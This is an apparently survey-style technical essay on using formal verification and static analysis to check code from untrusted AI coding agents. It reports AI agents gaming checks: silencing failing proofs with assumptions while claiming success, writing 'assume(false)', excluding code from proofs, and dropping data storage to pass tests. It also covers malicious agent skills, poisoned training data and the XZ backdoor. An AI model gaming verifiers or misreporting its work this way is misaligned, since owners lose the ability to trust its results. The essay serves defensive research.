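A high success rate means little if the specifications are weak. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which a model writes a solution in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had shown that they would finish and avoid certain errors, but not that they gave the right answers.

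The prompt explains much of this. Its example listed expected results in a form that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The proofs therefore assumed results that a reader might think they had proved.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification, and the share was similar on two other sets of problems. That figure slightly exaggerates the problem, because another 3.4% had postconditions written directly into the code, and some of those may have been good. The 94.7% of programs that had neither kind of postcondition is a better measure.

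Before releasing their system, Vempaty and colleagues found in an internal audit that about 27% of the components that had passed verification did not refer to the specification. They added an automatic check that rejects such components and takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. The check confirms that a postcondition mentions the specification, but not that the specification is adequate. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition refers to a condition named MaxCorrect, which requires only that the result is not negative. The function can return 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] and still pass.

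With the check in place, they tested the fully verified programs on hidden test cases. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.5%) failed, and on the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications could explain the failures, but so could faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and the study does not separate these causes.

On the second set, 1,316 programs passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked whether each program's specification was right, partly by turning the postcondition into a small program and trying it on correct and incorrect answers. Only 535 of the specifications (41%) passed. In most cases, then, the model had written a working program but a specification that would probably have let a faulty one through as well, even though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

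Mathematicians have the same difficulty with AI-written proofs. Xena reports that the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 papers does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. Xena also shows how a single detail can make a statement wrong. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the claim fails when a, b and c are all 0.

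In that example, the mistake makes the theorem impossible to prove, so someone would soon notice it. A specification that demands too little is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier.

An author can also attack the proof checker. In July 2026 the Lean project fixed a kernel bug that a malicious program could use to get any false statement accepted as proved. According to Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Checking a proof with several independent kernels therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Bugs like this are rare, and a hostile author will usually find it easier to weaken the specification.

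### Are cheap proofs enough to accept an untrusted author?

The argument for requiring proofs is that a proof, like the result of any sound analysis, holds whoever wrote the code. *The Prover Is the Judge* makes this point in favour of deductive verification. If proofs take little effort to produce, the argument goes, an owner can demand one for every change and stop worrying about the agent's motives.

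For some software this already works. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, passed its test suite and proved this property:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The round-trip property, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, holds for any data up to a stated maximum size and for every compression level. A property of this form would have exposed the backup app that swapped digits in phone numbers. But like the first attempt at specifying a sort, it is incomplete, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only files the program compressed itself, and an attacker would send a file made some other way. The test suite and other properties have to cover these gaps.

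Sceptics reply that most software has no specification worth proving it against. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs but argue that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. Antithesis observes in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that formal specifications are rarely complete, even for Raft, a much-studied protocol for keeping servers consistent. Antithesis sells testing, and Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so both have a commercial interest in the claim, but the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support it.

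*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed all the tests. A proof would have stopped this only if the specification had said that the database must keep what people put into it, a requirement so obvious that an owner might well forget to include it.

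The sceptics are right about complete specifications, but an owner doesn't always need to write one. When an agent rewrites an existing program, the old version can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents looked for faster versions of existing programs and proved them equivalent to the originals. The database agent could not have met that condition if the proof counted storing data as part of the original's behaviour. The method carries over any bugs or backdoors in the original, and it can't help with new features. Some of the gains were modest, and four scenarios showed no improvement.

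Partial specifications are useful too. Anthropic proved security properties of the 123 libraries, which is a smaller task than proving that they do everything their users expect. A bank may be unable to specify its whole software system but can still require that no transfer creates or destroys money. A saboteur would then have to do harm without breaking that rule.

When proofs are easy to produce, code from an untrusted author is acceptable for components with a short and complete specification, such as sorting, compression or a standard encryption routine, though the proofs only guarantee correct results. For most other software, proofs rule out only particular kinds of harm. No one seems to have measured how much of a typical program has a short and complete specification.

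### Who should write the specification

If the same agent writes the code and the specification, a proof shows only that the two agree. As with a flow policy, the owner should therefore decide what the program must do before the agent starts. The agent can still help translate the requirements into Dafny or Lean, since many owners can't write formal notation. But someone other than the agent has to review the translation, and the agent should not be able to edit it afterward.

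The reviewer has to read every definition the specification uses, because a name like MaxCorrect doesn't guarantee that the definition is right. This can be a lot of work. Xena describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Specifications for ordinary software will probably be much shorter, but a reviewer should be suspicious of one nearly as long as the program.

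The reviewer should check preconditions especially closely, because the proof doesn't cover inputs that violate them. The reviewer should also search for commands that switch the verifier off. In Dafny, for example, one attribute makes the verifier accept a statement as an axiom, and another makes it skip a piece of code. Breen and colleagues reject proofs that use such shortcuts, and they also reject missing or trivially true postconditions. A partial proof should not count either, because the code may violate the part of the specification that remains unproved. *Vero* (2026), a test in which agents build whole verified programs in Lean, gives credit only if the agent proves every part of the specification.

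Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing the specification by deliberately damaging the program. Their tool disables random pieces of the code and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably doesn't require whatever the missing piece did. To rediscover the problem with repeated requests, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts on three functions in IronFleet. A computer can make that many attempts in a reasonable time, and nobody has to guess what a saboteur might do. They also recommend having a specification tested by people who didn't write it.

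An owner who can't read the formulas can still judge examples. The reviewer can run the specification on a few inputs and show the owner some outputs it would accept. If it accepts 0 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7], the owner will know that something is wrong.

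## What the analyzer does not see or has to trust

Every static guarantee rests on assumptions like the ones seL4's developers publish, whether or not anyone has written them down. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. A saboteur who can't get past a sound analyzer can look for a weak spot there instead. These are its main parts, leaving hardware aside:

| Part of the trusted base | Documented case | Main defence |
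|---|---|---|
| Code outside the analysis, such as build scripts, test data and libraries | The XZ Utils backdoor, 2024 | Restrict what the build can read, and compare independent builds |
| Language features that the tool skips | Reflection in tools for Java | Forbid the features |
| Statements that the tool accepts from the author | An AI agent that silenced failing proofs with an assumption | Give someone else control of them |
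| The compiler | Ken Thompson's self-reproducing backdoor, 1984 | Diverse double-compiling |
| The analyzer | Fifty bugs in Frama-C, 2012 | Random testing, or a proof that the analyzer is sound |

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In March 2024 the database developer Andres Freund noticed that ssh logins on a Debian system were using too much processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils, and announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that someone had planted a backdoor there.

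The attacker hid most of the malicious code in two files in the project's test folder, disguised as compressed test data. A compression project needs damaged files as test cases, so odd binary data looks normal there. Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files. The trigger code that activated them was only in the release tarballs, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download and build. The project's maintainer confirmed in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024) that an account named Jia Tan had created and signed these tarballs, and that the trigger code was never in the project's Git repository.

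When a distribution built the library, the trigger code extracted prebuilt machine code from a test file. The build then linked that code into liblzma, according to *CVE-2024-3094 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A clean Eva report on every C file in the repository could have been correct, and the library would still have contained the backdoor.

Analyzing OpenSSH, the software that includes sshd, would have helped even less, because OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) explains that some distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and that systemd's library loads liblzma. Once loaded, the malicious code in liblzma replaced a function that sshd uses to check signatures. An analyzer would probably have used a stub that described the original function.

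The tarball's extra line did not stand out, because release packages normally differ from the repository by including generated files that make the software easier to build. The attacker also had time to earn trust. Przymus and Durieux date the account's activity from October 2021, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows it merging changes directly into the project by December 2022. After Freund's announcement, CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) advised people to return to an older version, and Larhzu published clean releases two months later.

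### Checking the build as well as the program

Program analyzers ignore build code, and a poisoned build can switch the analyzers off, as Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) point out in *Build Code is Still Code*. They report that the Linux kernel has more than 200,000 lines of build code.

Pappas and Gazzillo propose giving each phase of a build only the permissions it needs. Compiling, for example, should not require test data. Their prototype, Foreman, runs each phase and checks which files it accessed. With the single rule that the compile phase of XZ Utils must not access the test files, Foreman reported exactly the two malicious files. The rule would make sense to someone who had never heard of the attack, although Pappas and Gazzillo chose it with the attack in mind. The same rule would have produced dozens of false alarms in the earlier configuration phase, which accesses test files for legitimate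 reasons. Foreman reports a violation only after the phase has run, so a cautious owner would run the build in a sandbox that blocks forbidden access.

Another defence is to let anyone regenerate the release tarball from the repository bit for bit, so that reviewers can concentrate on the repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) describes checking the differences between the two by hand as hard and boring work, because so many files are generated or copied.

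Distributions can also compare builds if they are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same executable. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes building a package a second time from independently obtained source code and checking that the two results are identical. Malka (2025) makes the case at greater length in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. But according to Freund, the XZ script acted only when it detected a Debian or RPM package build. NixOS uses neither format, so both builds would probably have been clean and therefore identical, which is why the comparison has to use the same kind of build that users receive.

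AI coding agents routinely edit build files and add test data, so an owner who analyzes only the agent's C or Rust code leaves the same gap. The owner can require separate approval for build changes and refuse any binary file that nobody can regenerate from readable source.

### Features that analyzers skip on purpose

Sometimes an analyzer reads the right files but ignores some of what the code does. *In Defense of Soundiness*, the 2015 manifesto that introduced the word "soundy", lists common examples by language. Tools for Java often ignore reflection, which can hide much of a program from the analysis. They also ignore native code, which can change the program's data in ways the analysis misses. Tools for JavaScript may miss code that the program loads while it runs, and data that passes through the web page itself. Tools for C may ignore pointer arithmetic or jumps that leave several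 functions at once.

Toolmakers could handle these features soundly by assuming the worst, but the results would usually be too imprecise to use, and the analysis might never finish. The manifesto says many published papers mention such omissions only in passing or not at all.

The claim that no realistic tool avoids these omissions applies to analyses of whole programs in mainstream languages. It doesn't cover type systems, which check one part of a program at a time, although according to the manifesto TypeScript's type system is also unsound. Astrée's results on Airbus software are arguably an exception, partly because Astrée doesn't accept recursion and other difficult features, which flight software doesn't need.

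An owner can use the same approach with an AI agent by having a simple rule checker reject any code that uses reflection, eval or run-time loading. The agent can usually find another way to do the job. Some frameworks depend on reflection, though, and their own code would need an exception.

### What the author tells the analyzer

Most sound tools need help from a person. Some of this help is safe to accept from anyone, because the tool checks it.

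| Input | Does the tool check it? | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types, flow labels and loop invariants | Yes | The check fails |
| Ranges of inputs, stubs for libraries, description of the machine | No | The analysis leaves out runs that can happen |
| Starting points and the list of files | No | The analysis leaves out code |
| Axioms and assumptions in a proof | No | The tool may prove something false |
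| Declassifications and dismissed warnings | No | A real violation stays hidden |

A verifier shows that a program meets condition C under assumptions H by proving the formula H ⇒ C. If H can never be true, this formula is true for every C, so proving it does not show that the program meets C. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0, and so holds whatever its conclusion is. The paper describes automatic checks for such theorems in Lean, as well as checks that flag axioms and the placeholder "sorry", which lets Lean accept a theorem without a proof.

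AI agents have already used assumptions in this way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites an industrial report of a coding agent that suppressed failing proofs with an assumption and still reported success. In a separate research project, a model learned to satisfy the verifier by writing "assume(false)", which makes any claim provable. Training or instructions that reward a passing check are enough to explain both cases, without any intent to harm the user.

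A tool's settings can also keep it from checking the code that matters. The XZ backdoor relied on a feature called ifunc, which lets a library choose between versions of a function when it starts. In July 2023, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects with random inputs, to build XZ Utils with ifunc turned off. Jia Tan gave a plausible reason, that ifunc conflicted with a memory checker, and the service's maintainers accepted the change. A reviewer who checked only that the tests still passed would have had no reason to object.

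Philipp built a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs but can't approve their own work. After a human and separate reviewing agents check a specification, the system blocks the agents implementing it from editing it. A manifest lists every assumption and every other trusted item, with a reason for each. A tool compares the manifest with the code, and the check fails if an assumption is missing from the manifest. Another agent then repeats all the checks from a clean copy.

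Philipp tested the system by planting defects. Its verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules let defects through in six places, which Philipp then fixed. These tools run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. It would be safer to keep the analyzer, its settings and the list of accepted exceptions on a machine the agent cannot write to.

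The agent can argue that a warning is false, but a person or an independent tool should decide whether to dismiss it. Each dismissal should apply to one warning in one version of the code, because an exception for a whole file also covers anything the agent adds to that file later.

### A compiler that reproduces its own backdoor

An analyzer for C or Rust checks source code, but the computer runs the machine code that the compiler produces from it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could add a backdoor to the login program whenever it compiled that program, even if the program's source code was clean. Anyone who read the compiler's source might still find the code that added the backdoor, so Thompson described a second step. The compiler would also recognize its own source and insert both pieces of malicious code into the new compiler. The attacker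 could then delete them from the compiler's source, and every later version compiled with the corrupted compiler would still contain them.

David A. Wheeler, who also studied the vote-counting programs, developed a defence called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check whether the first one matches its source. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes the method and common misunderstandings about it.

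Let A be the compiler under test, in executable form, and let s be its source code. Let T be a different compiler for the same language, and write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling s with an earlier copy of itself. The test then has four steps:

1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is A again, so c(s, A) = A.
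2. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s with B, which gives C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B normally contain different instructions, because T translates programs differently from the compiler that built A. But if A is a faithful translation of s, both do what s describes, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and C is identical to A. If A contains a hidden backdoor, C will differ from A, because neither s nor T introduces that backdoor into C. When a different compiler built A, step 2 uses that compiler's source instead of s.

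Wheeler published the method in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation, which includes a formal proof. In the dissertation, he applied the method to four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had corrupted on purpose.

T can contain backdoors as long as none of them affects this test. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, which is much harder because the defender can choose T after the attack. The compiler that built A has to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and settings. Otherwise, a harmless difference such as a date stored in the file could make the comparison fail.

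A match shows only that A corresponds to s. If s contains a backdoor, A and C will both contain it, and the test will succeed. Wheeler gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. The test would typically not detect this. It also can't show that the compiler is free of ordinary bugs. Defective hardware could undermine the test too, and comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

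An AI agent can rarely replace the compiler, but it can often change the compiler's version or settings. One of the 40 vote-counting programs did its harm through a compiler option alone. Taking these settings out of the agent's control is therefore more urgent than testing the compiler for a Thompson-style backdoor. For the most critical software, the owner can extend the proof to the compiled code, as the seL4 project has done for some processors.

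### Fifty bugs in Frama-C

Analyzers are large programs and have bugs. *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs* (Cuoq, Monate and colleagues, 2012) describes testing Frama-C with Csmith, a generator of random C programs that had exposed hundreds of compiler bugs. Frama-C then had about 300,000 lines of code, and industry was already using some of its tools.

They checked the analyzer against the running program rather than against another analyzer, because different analyzers approximate in different ways. Each Csmith program calculates a checksum of its variables. They first made Frama-C's value analysis, the predecessor of Eva, work with single values instead of sets, and compared its checksum with that of the compiled program. They then ran the analysis normally and had it output its conclusions about the variables at the end of the program, such as 3 ≤ x ≤ 7. They inserted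 these conclusions into the program and ran it to see whether they were true.

Two other tests covered parts of Frama-C that rewrite programs. One replaces a calculation with its result when that result is always the same. The other, the slicer, removes everything that does not affect a chosen result. Each rewritten program had to produce the same checksum as the original.

The tests revealed fifty bugs, spread over the front end (which reads the C code), the value analysis and the two rewriting tools. The slicer accounted for 22 reports. Some bugs only caused a crash or a badly printed program, but others could make the analysis wrong. For instance, C lets a program store a number in a field only a few bits wide and copy the result to another variable in the same statement. If the field has three bits, storing 9 leaves 1, and the other variable should also receive 1, but Frama-C's front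 end copied the original 9.

Cuoq and colleagues fixed the bugs, and several months of processor time spent testing the next release turned up no new ones. They describe almost all the bugs as obscure, and some could occur only in programs that industrial coding rules forbid. This is less reassuring when a hostile author can write unusual code on purpose. Csmith's programs are also supposed to contain no run-time errors, so the experiment could not systematically test whether Frama-C warns about real ones. NIST later tested this with Juliet, but its programs are simple.

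### Proving the analyzer correct

*Verasco*, a thesis on verified static analysis, warns that a soundness bug in the analyzer would nullify its guarantees. The analyzer Verasco, presented in 2015, has a machine-checked proof that it is sound. Like Astrée and Eva, it uses abstract interpretation to prove that a C program has no run-time errors. It works with the verified compiler CompCert, so the guarantee also holds for the compiled code, according to *A formally-verified C static analyzer*. It does not accept programs that use recursion or request memory while running, which rules out most ordinary software.

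In *Formal Verification of a C Value Analysis Based on Abstract Interpretation*, Blazy, Laporte and colleagues (2013) proved that an interval analysis always includes every value a variable can have. They kept the proof manageable by not proving anything about widening, the shortcut that stops the analyzer from following a loop forever. Instead, a verified check confirms at the end that another pass through the loop would add no new values. If widening goes wrong, this check fails and the program gets no guarantee.

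### Faults found in 2025 and 2026

Deductive verifiers have several layers, and recent work has found or explained faults in most of them. A front end first translates the program into a simpler language. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) sets out conditions under which this translation is sound. It traces eight known bugs in the verifiers Prusti, VerCors and Nagini to violations of these conditions, and checking the conditions could have caught all eight. In one of these bugs, VerCors treated two C number types of different sizes as the same type, much like the mismatch in Åkesson's warhead program.

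The next layer, which turns the simpler program into formulas, did better in one large test. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested Boogie, which Dafny relies on, with hundreds of thousands of small generated programs. Boogie never accepted an incorrect program, but it rejected about 20% of the correct ones. According to the paper, such programs are unlikely to trigger bugs in Z3, the solver that checks the formulas.

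Solvers are a weak point because their most important result, "unsatisfiable", is hard to check. It means that no values violate the property, so the solver returns no values to test, whereas anyone can test a violation it finds. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3, and in three programs that check solvers' proofs.

Philipp's remedy is to make the solver produce a certificate, a list of small steps that a verified checker can follow. Suppose that x and y are each true or false and must satisfy four conditions:

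1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, which breaks condition 2. The certificate's fifth line is therefore "x", with conditions 1 and 2 listed as the reason. With x true, condition 3 makes y true, which breaks condition 4, so the conditions contradict each other. Because the checker doesn't have to search for an argument, it can be small enough to verify.

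Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 answers that the verifier Verus needed for 20 Rust packages. Certifying them took about as long as the original verification. The packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. Users still have to trust all but the last step of Verus's translation from Rust.

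Proof checkers need this scrutiny too. Linux checks that small programs in a format called eBPF are safe before running them inside its kernel. A proof checker called BCF checked safety proofs that came with the program. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in BCF, seven of which involved proof steps that it checked too weakly or not at all. One false step could be enough for BCF to accept an unsafe program. Some of these bugs came to light when a rule in BCF could not be proved sound. Keel is a replacement for BCF with a verified checker.

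Type checkers have had similar faults. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) studies 30 reports from 2022 to 2025 of programs that Rust's compiler accepted but arguably should have rejected. Most of the compiler bugs had existed since the affected feature first appeared, and some could lead to memory errors. Sim and colleagues found that two existing tools, AddressSanitizer and Miri, can detect those memory errors when the program runs, so an owner who can't trust the code's author can run these tools even on safe Rust.

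Fixing a soundness bug in the analyzer protects only code analyzed after the fix. The owner should run the new version on everything the old one accepted, including unchanged code. A program that now fails may have relied on the bug by accident rather than through sabotage, but it has lost its guarantee and needs another review.

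## What has been measured on code from and for AI agents

Researchers have tested static tools on code written for or by AI agents in two main ways. Some put malicious code into add-ons for agents and counted how much of it scanners caught. Others gave agents ordinary programming tasks and counted the security flaws the agents left by accident. Almost all the static tools in these studies were bug finders, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a sound analyzer would catch.

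### Malicious skills and poisoned training data

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex can load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular job. Anyone can publish a skill, and an agent often follows the skill's instructions as if they came from the user.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a scanner that scores each skill on five checks. It looks for dangerous commands, data with unusual statistics, paths from a secret to the network, odd combinations of libraries, and code that does more than the skill's description admits. The scanner is not sound. They ran it on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, which they made themselves, mostly by inserting harmful code into real skills. It caught 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of attack:

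| Attack | Samples | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data to an outsider | 28 | 93% |
| Hiding code inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Misleading the agent with written instructions | 12 | 42% |
| Fetching and running a script from elsewhere | 29 | 28% |
| Deleting the user's files or damaging their permissions | 11 | 0% |

The scanner did best where the attack left a trace in the structure of the code, such as a secret being sent over the network. The 11 destructive skills left no such trace, because they used the same standard functions as any clean-up script. Chen, Ji and colleagues call this a fundamental blind spot of static analysis, which seems too strong, because their scanner had no rule about which files a skill may delete. An owner could require that a skill delete files only in its own working folder, and a sound analyzer would then raise an alarm unless it could prove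 that the script obeys this rule for every file path it might compute. It would often be simpler to run the skill in a sandbox that can't reach any other folder. The written instructions are a harder problem, because they are in English, which a program analyzer can't analyze.

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared several scanners on 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Ten of the malicious skills came from a public marketplace, and the researchers built the other 81, apparently with help from a language model. Two scanners that used only fixed rules flagged 26 and 31 of the malicious tasks. The best outside scanner, which also used a language model to judge what each skill was for, flagged 50 of the malicious tasks and 4 of the harmless ones. The antivirus service VirusTotal flagged none.

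Zhuang and colleagues' reviewer, a language model with special instructions, flagged 80 of the 91 malicious tasks and only 2 of the harmless ones. It had an advantage because its instructions drew on expert analysis of plausible attacks and the same team had built most of the tasks. If a reviewer misses a malicious skill, the model using it may carry out the attack. When the researchers gave eight models the skills and a minimal set of tools, they carried out the attack in 17 to 75 of the 91 tasks, depending on the model.

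Cisco's scanner, one of the rule-based scanners in that comparison, had a much higher detection rate in a later test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills from public collections. It caught 73 of the malicious skills, or 91%, compared with 29% in AgentTrap, but it also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. A detection rate depends heavily on the samples and settings, and it means little without the false alarm rate.

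Truong-Le and colleagues then had a team of language models judge each skill, and varied the evidence they received:

| Evidence besides the skill itself | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 21 |
| Findings from static rules | 28 | 3 |
| Record of a run in a sandbox | 63 | 5 |
| Both | 68 | 5 |

Most of the improvement came from running the skill. The static findings on their own made the models too lenient, perhaps because a skill with few findings looked safe.

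An attacker can also target an agent through its training data. In Improta's experiment with poisoned training code, Semgrep did better than the two methods that examine a model's internals. When 60 of the roughly 1,200 training samples were poisoned, Semgrep found 35 of them and also flagged 80 clean samples. A person had chosen the insecure code on purpose, but each poisoned sample looked like an ordinary mistake.

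### Flaws that agents write by accident

Sabotage is harder to recognize if an agent's ordinary code already has many security flaws. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents' code for such flaws with 105 tasks from 41 open-source C and C++ projects. Each task was based on a past change in which a human programmer introduced a memory error while adding a feature. The agent received the project as it stood before that change and a description of the feature that did not mention security. The benchmark then ran the project's tests, tried a known attack on the result and scanned it with Semgrep.

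The best combination, SWE-agent with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code in 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure in 23.8%, so about half of its working solutions had a known flaw or a Semgrep warning. The warnings are weak evidence of a vulnerability. When the researchers checked 120 flagged programs by hand, 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under some conditions, and 50% had no real problem.

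Nobody tried a sound analyzer such as Eva or Astrée on this code, although both are built to detect memory errors. It would have been hard, because the projects averaged 555,000 lines and were ordinary software rather than flight-control code.

Agents have since become much better at writing code that works, but not clearly better at writing code that is secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best agent for security, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted attack in only 25.1%. The two studies used different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Both also chose tasks where programmers had already made mistakes, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so flawed code is probably less common in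 everyday work.

Wu and colleagues graded the code by attacking the running program, partly because they thought static analyzers match patterns in code rather than analyse its behaviour. That is true of many bug finders but not of tools like Eva. They also found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see a record. A sound analyzer would also have missed these weaknesses unless someone had written the policy down.

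With so many accidental flaws, a reviewer who finds one can't infer much about the agent's motives.

### A prover on code written by agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* reports the closest thing to a trial of a sound tool on AI-written code. Agents wrote about 76,000 lines of security software, with no instructions to plant anything harmful, and the tool GNATprove proved all the code it covered free of run-time errors. For some parts, including the AES encryption routines, it also proved that the code computes the right results.

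Some faults survived the proofs. In the code for SSH, the protocol for remote logins, both sides derive encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

| | Order of the values |
|---|---|
| Standard | K, H, X, session identifier |
| Agent's code | K, X, H, session identifier |

GNATprove accepted the code because nobody had specified the order. The first part of the connection also seemed to work because it did not use these keys. The mistake appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, which someone else had written. A test written by the same agent might have repeated the error.

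The agent also silenced failing proofs by adding an assumption. A human reviewer noticed, and the project banned the practice. The agent then began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. The project could not ban all exclusions, because the prover can't handle some code, such as code that manages network connections. A person still has to review each exclusion.

The agent still saved a lot of human time. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable version of one encryption scheme and prove that it had no run-time errors, while the agent needed about six hours of human supervision. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the amount of human work involved is becoming a weaker reason not to demand such proofs.

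### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and tried to repair them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. (DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it.) The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, by DARPA's count. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws.

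The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old bugs. Most of the flaws imitated honest mistakes, but at least four were backdoors, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final based on the teams' code and the competition's records. Three were easy to repair because a text string marked the code to delete. The fourth was disguised, and nobody produced a valid patch for it.

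The systems combined language models with fuzzers. A fuzzer tries random inputs quickly, but it rarely gets far if the program accepts only input in a complicated format. The models read the code, worked out the format and wrote short scripts to generate suitable inputs, which the fuzzer then varied. Static tools helped the models decide where to look, for instance by listing calls to risky functions. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. To repair a flaw, a model wrote a patch, and the system then rebuilt the program, retried the triggering input and usually ran the project's tests.

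Zhang and colleagues later measured how much of this a fuzzer could do alone. Under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to the language models. For 15 of those 22, the system had received a particular change to examine rather than a whole program. This is encouraging for reviewing agents' work, which also arrives as a series of changes.

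None of these systems was sound. They could prove that a flaw exists by finding an input that triggers it, but they couldn't prove that a program has no flaws. The contest also favoured flaws with an effect that a machine can recognize, such as a crash. A program that swaps digits in phone numbers doesn't crash, so a fuzzer would need an extra check on the results to detect the swap.

The patches had a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents, both running on the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an input that triggered each flaw and asked them to fix it. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

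The final included a small test of whether the systems could judge warnings from a static analyzer. The organizers sent out 13 warnings, five of them false. One system judged 10 correctly and another 9, mostly by asking a language model. Three teams relied mainly on finding an input that triggered the reported error. They could not identify false warnings this way, because failing to trigger an error, even after many attempts, does not show that the error is impossible.

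### Letting a sound analyzer decide

A sound analyzer can show that an error is impossible, at least in a small piece of code. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, used this to sort warnings about Android's device drivers. Here is one of their examples, cut down to its core:

```
int items[16];
if (value > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = value;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
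    items[i] = input[i];
```

The user controls value, a 64-bit number. The second line rejects anything above 16, the length of the array, but accepts negative numbers. Because n holds only 32 bits, a value of −(2³² − 17) sets n to 17, and the loop writes to items[16], which is past the end of the array. A human reviewer and an earlier filter based on a language model had both dismissed the warning about this code.

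Li and colleagues' system, Evident, has a language model write a small C program that sets up the necessary data and calls the suspicious code. The inputs that matter must cover the full range of their type, which here includes negative numbers, so the model can't limit them to convenient values. After some automatic checks of the program, Eva analyzes it. Evident drops the warning only if Eva proves that the error can't occur.

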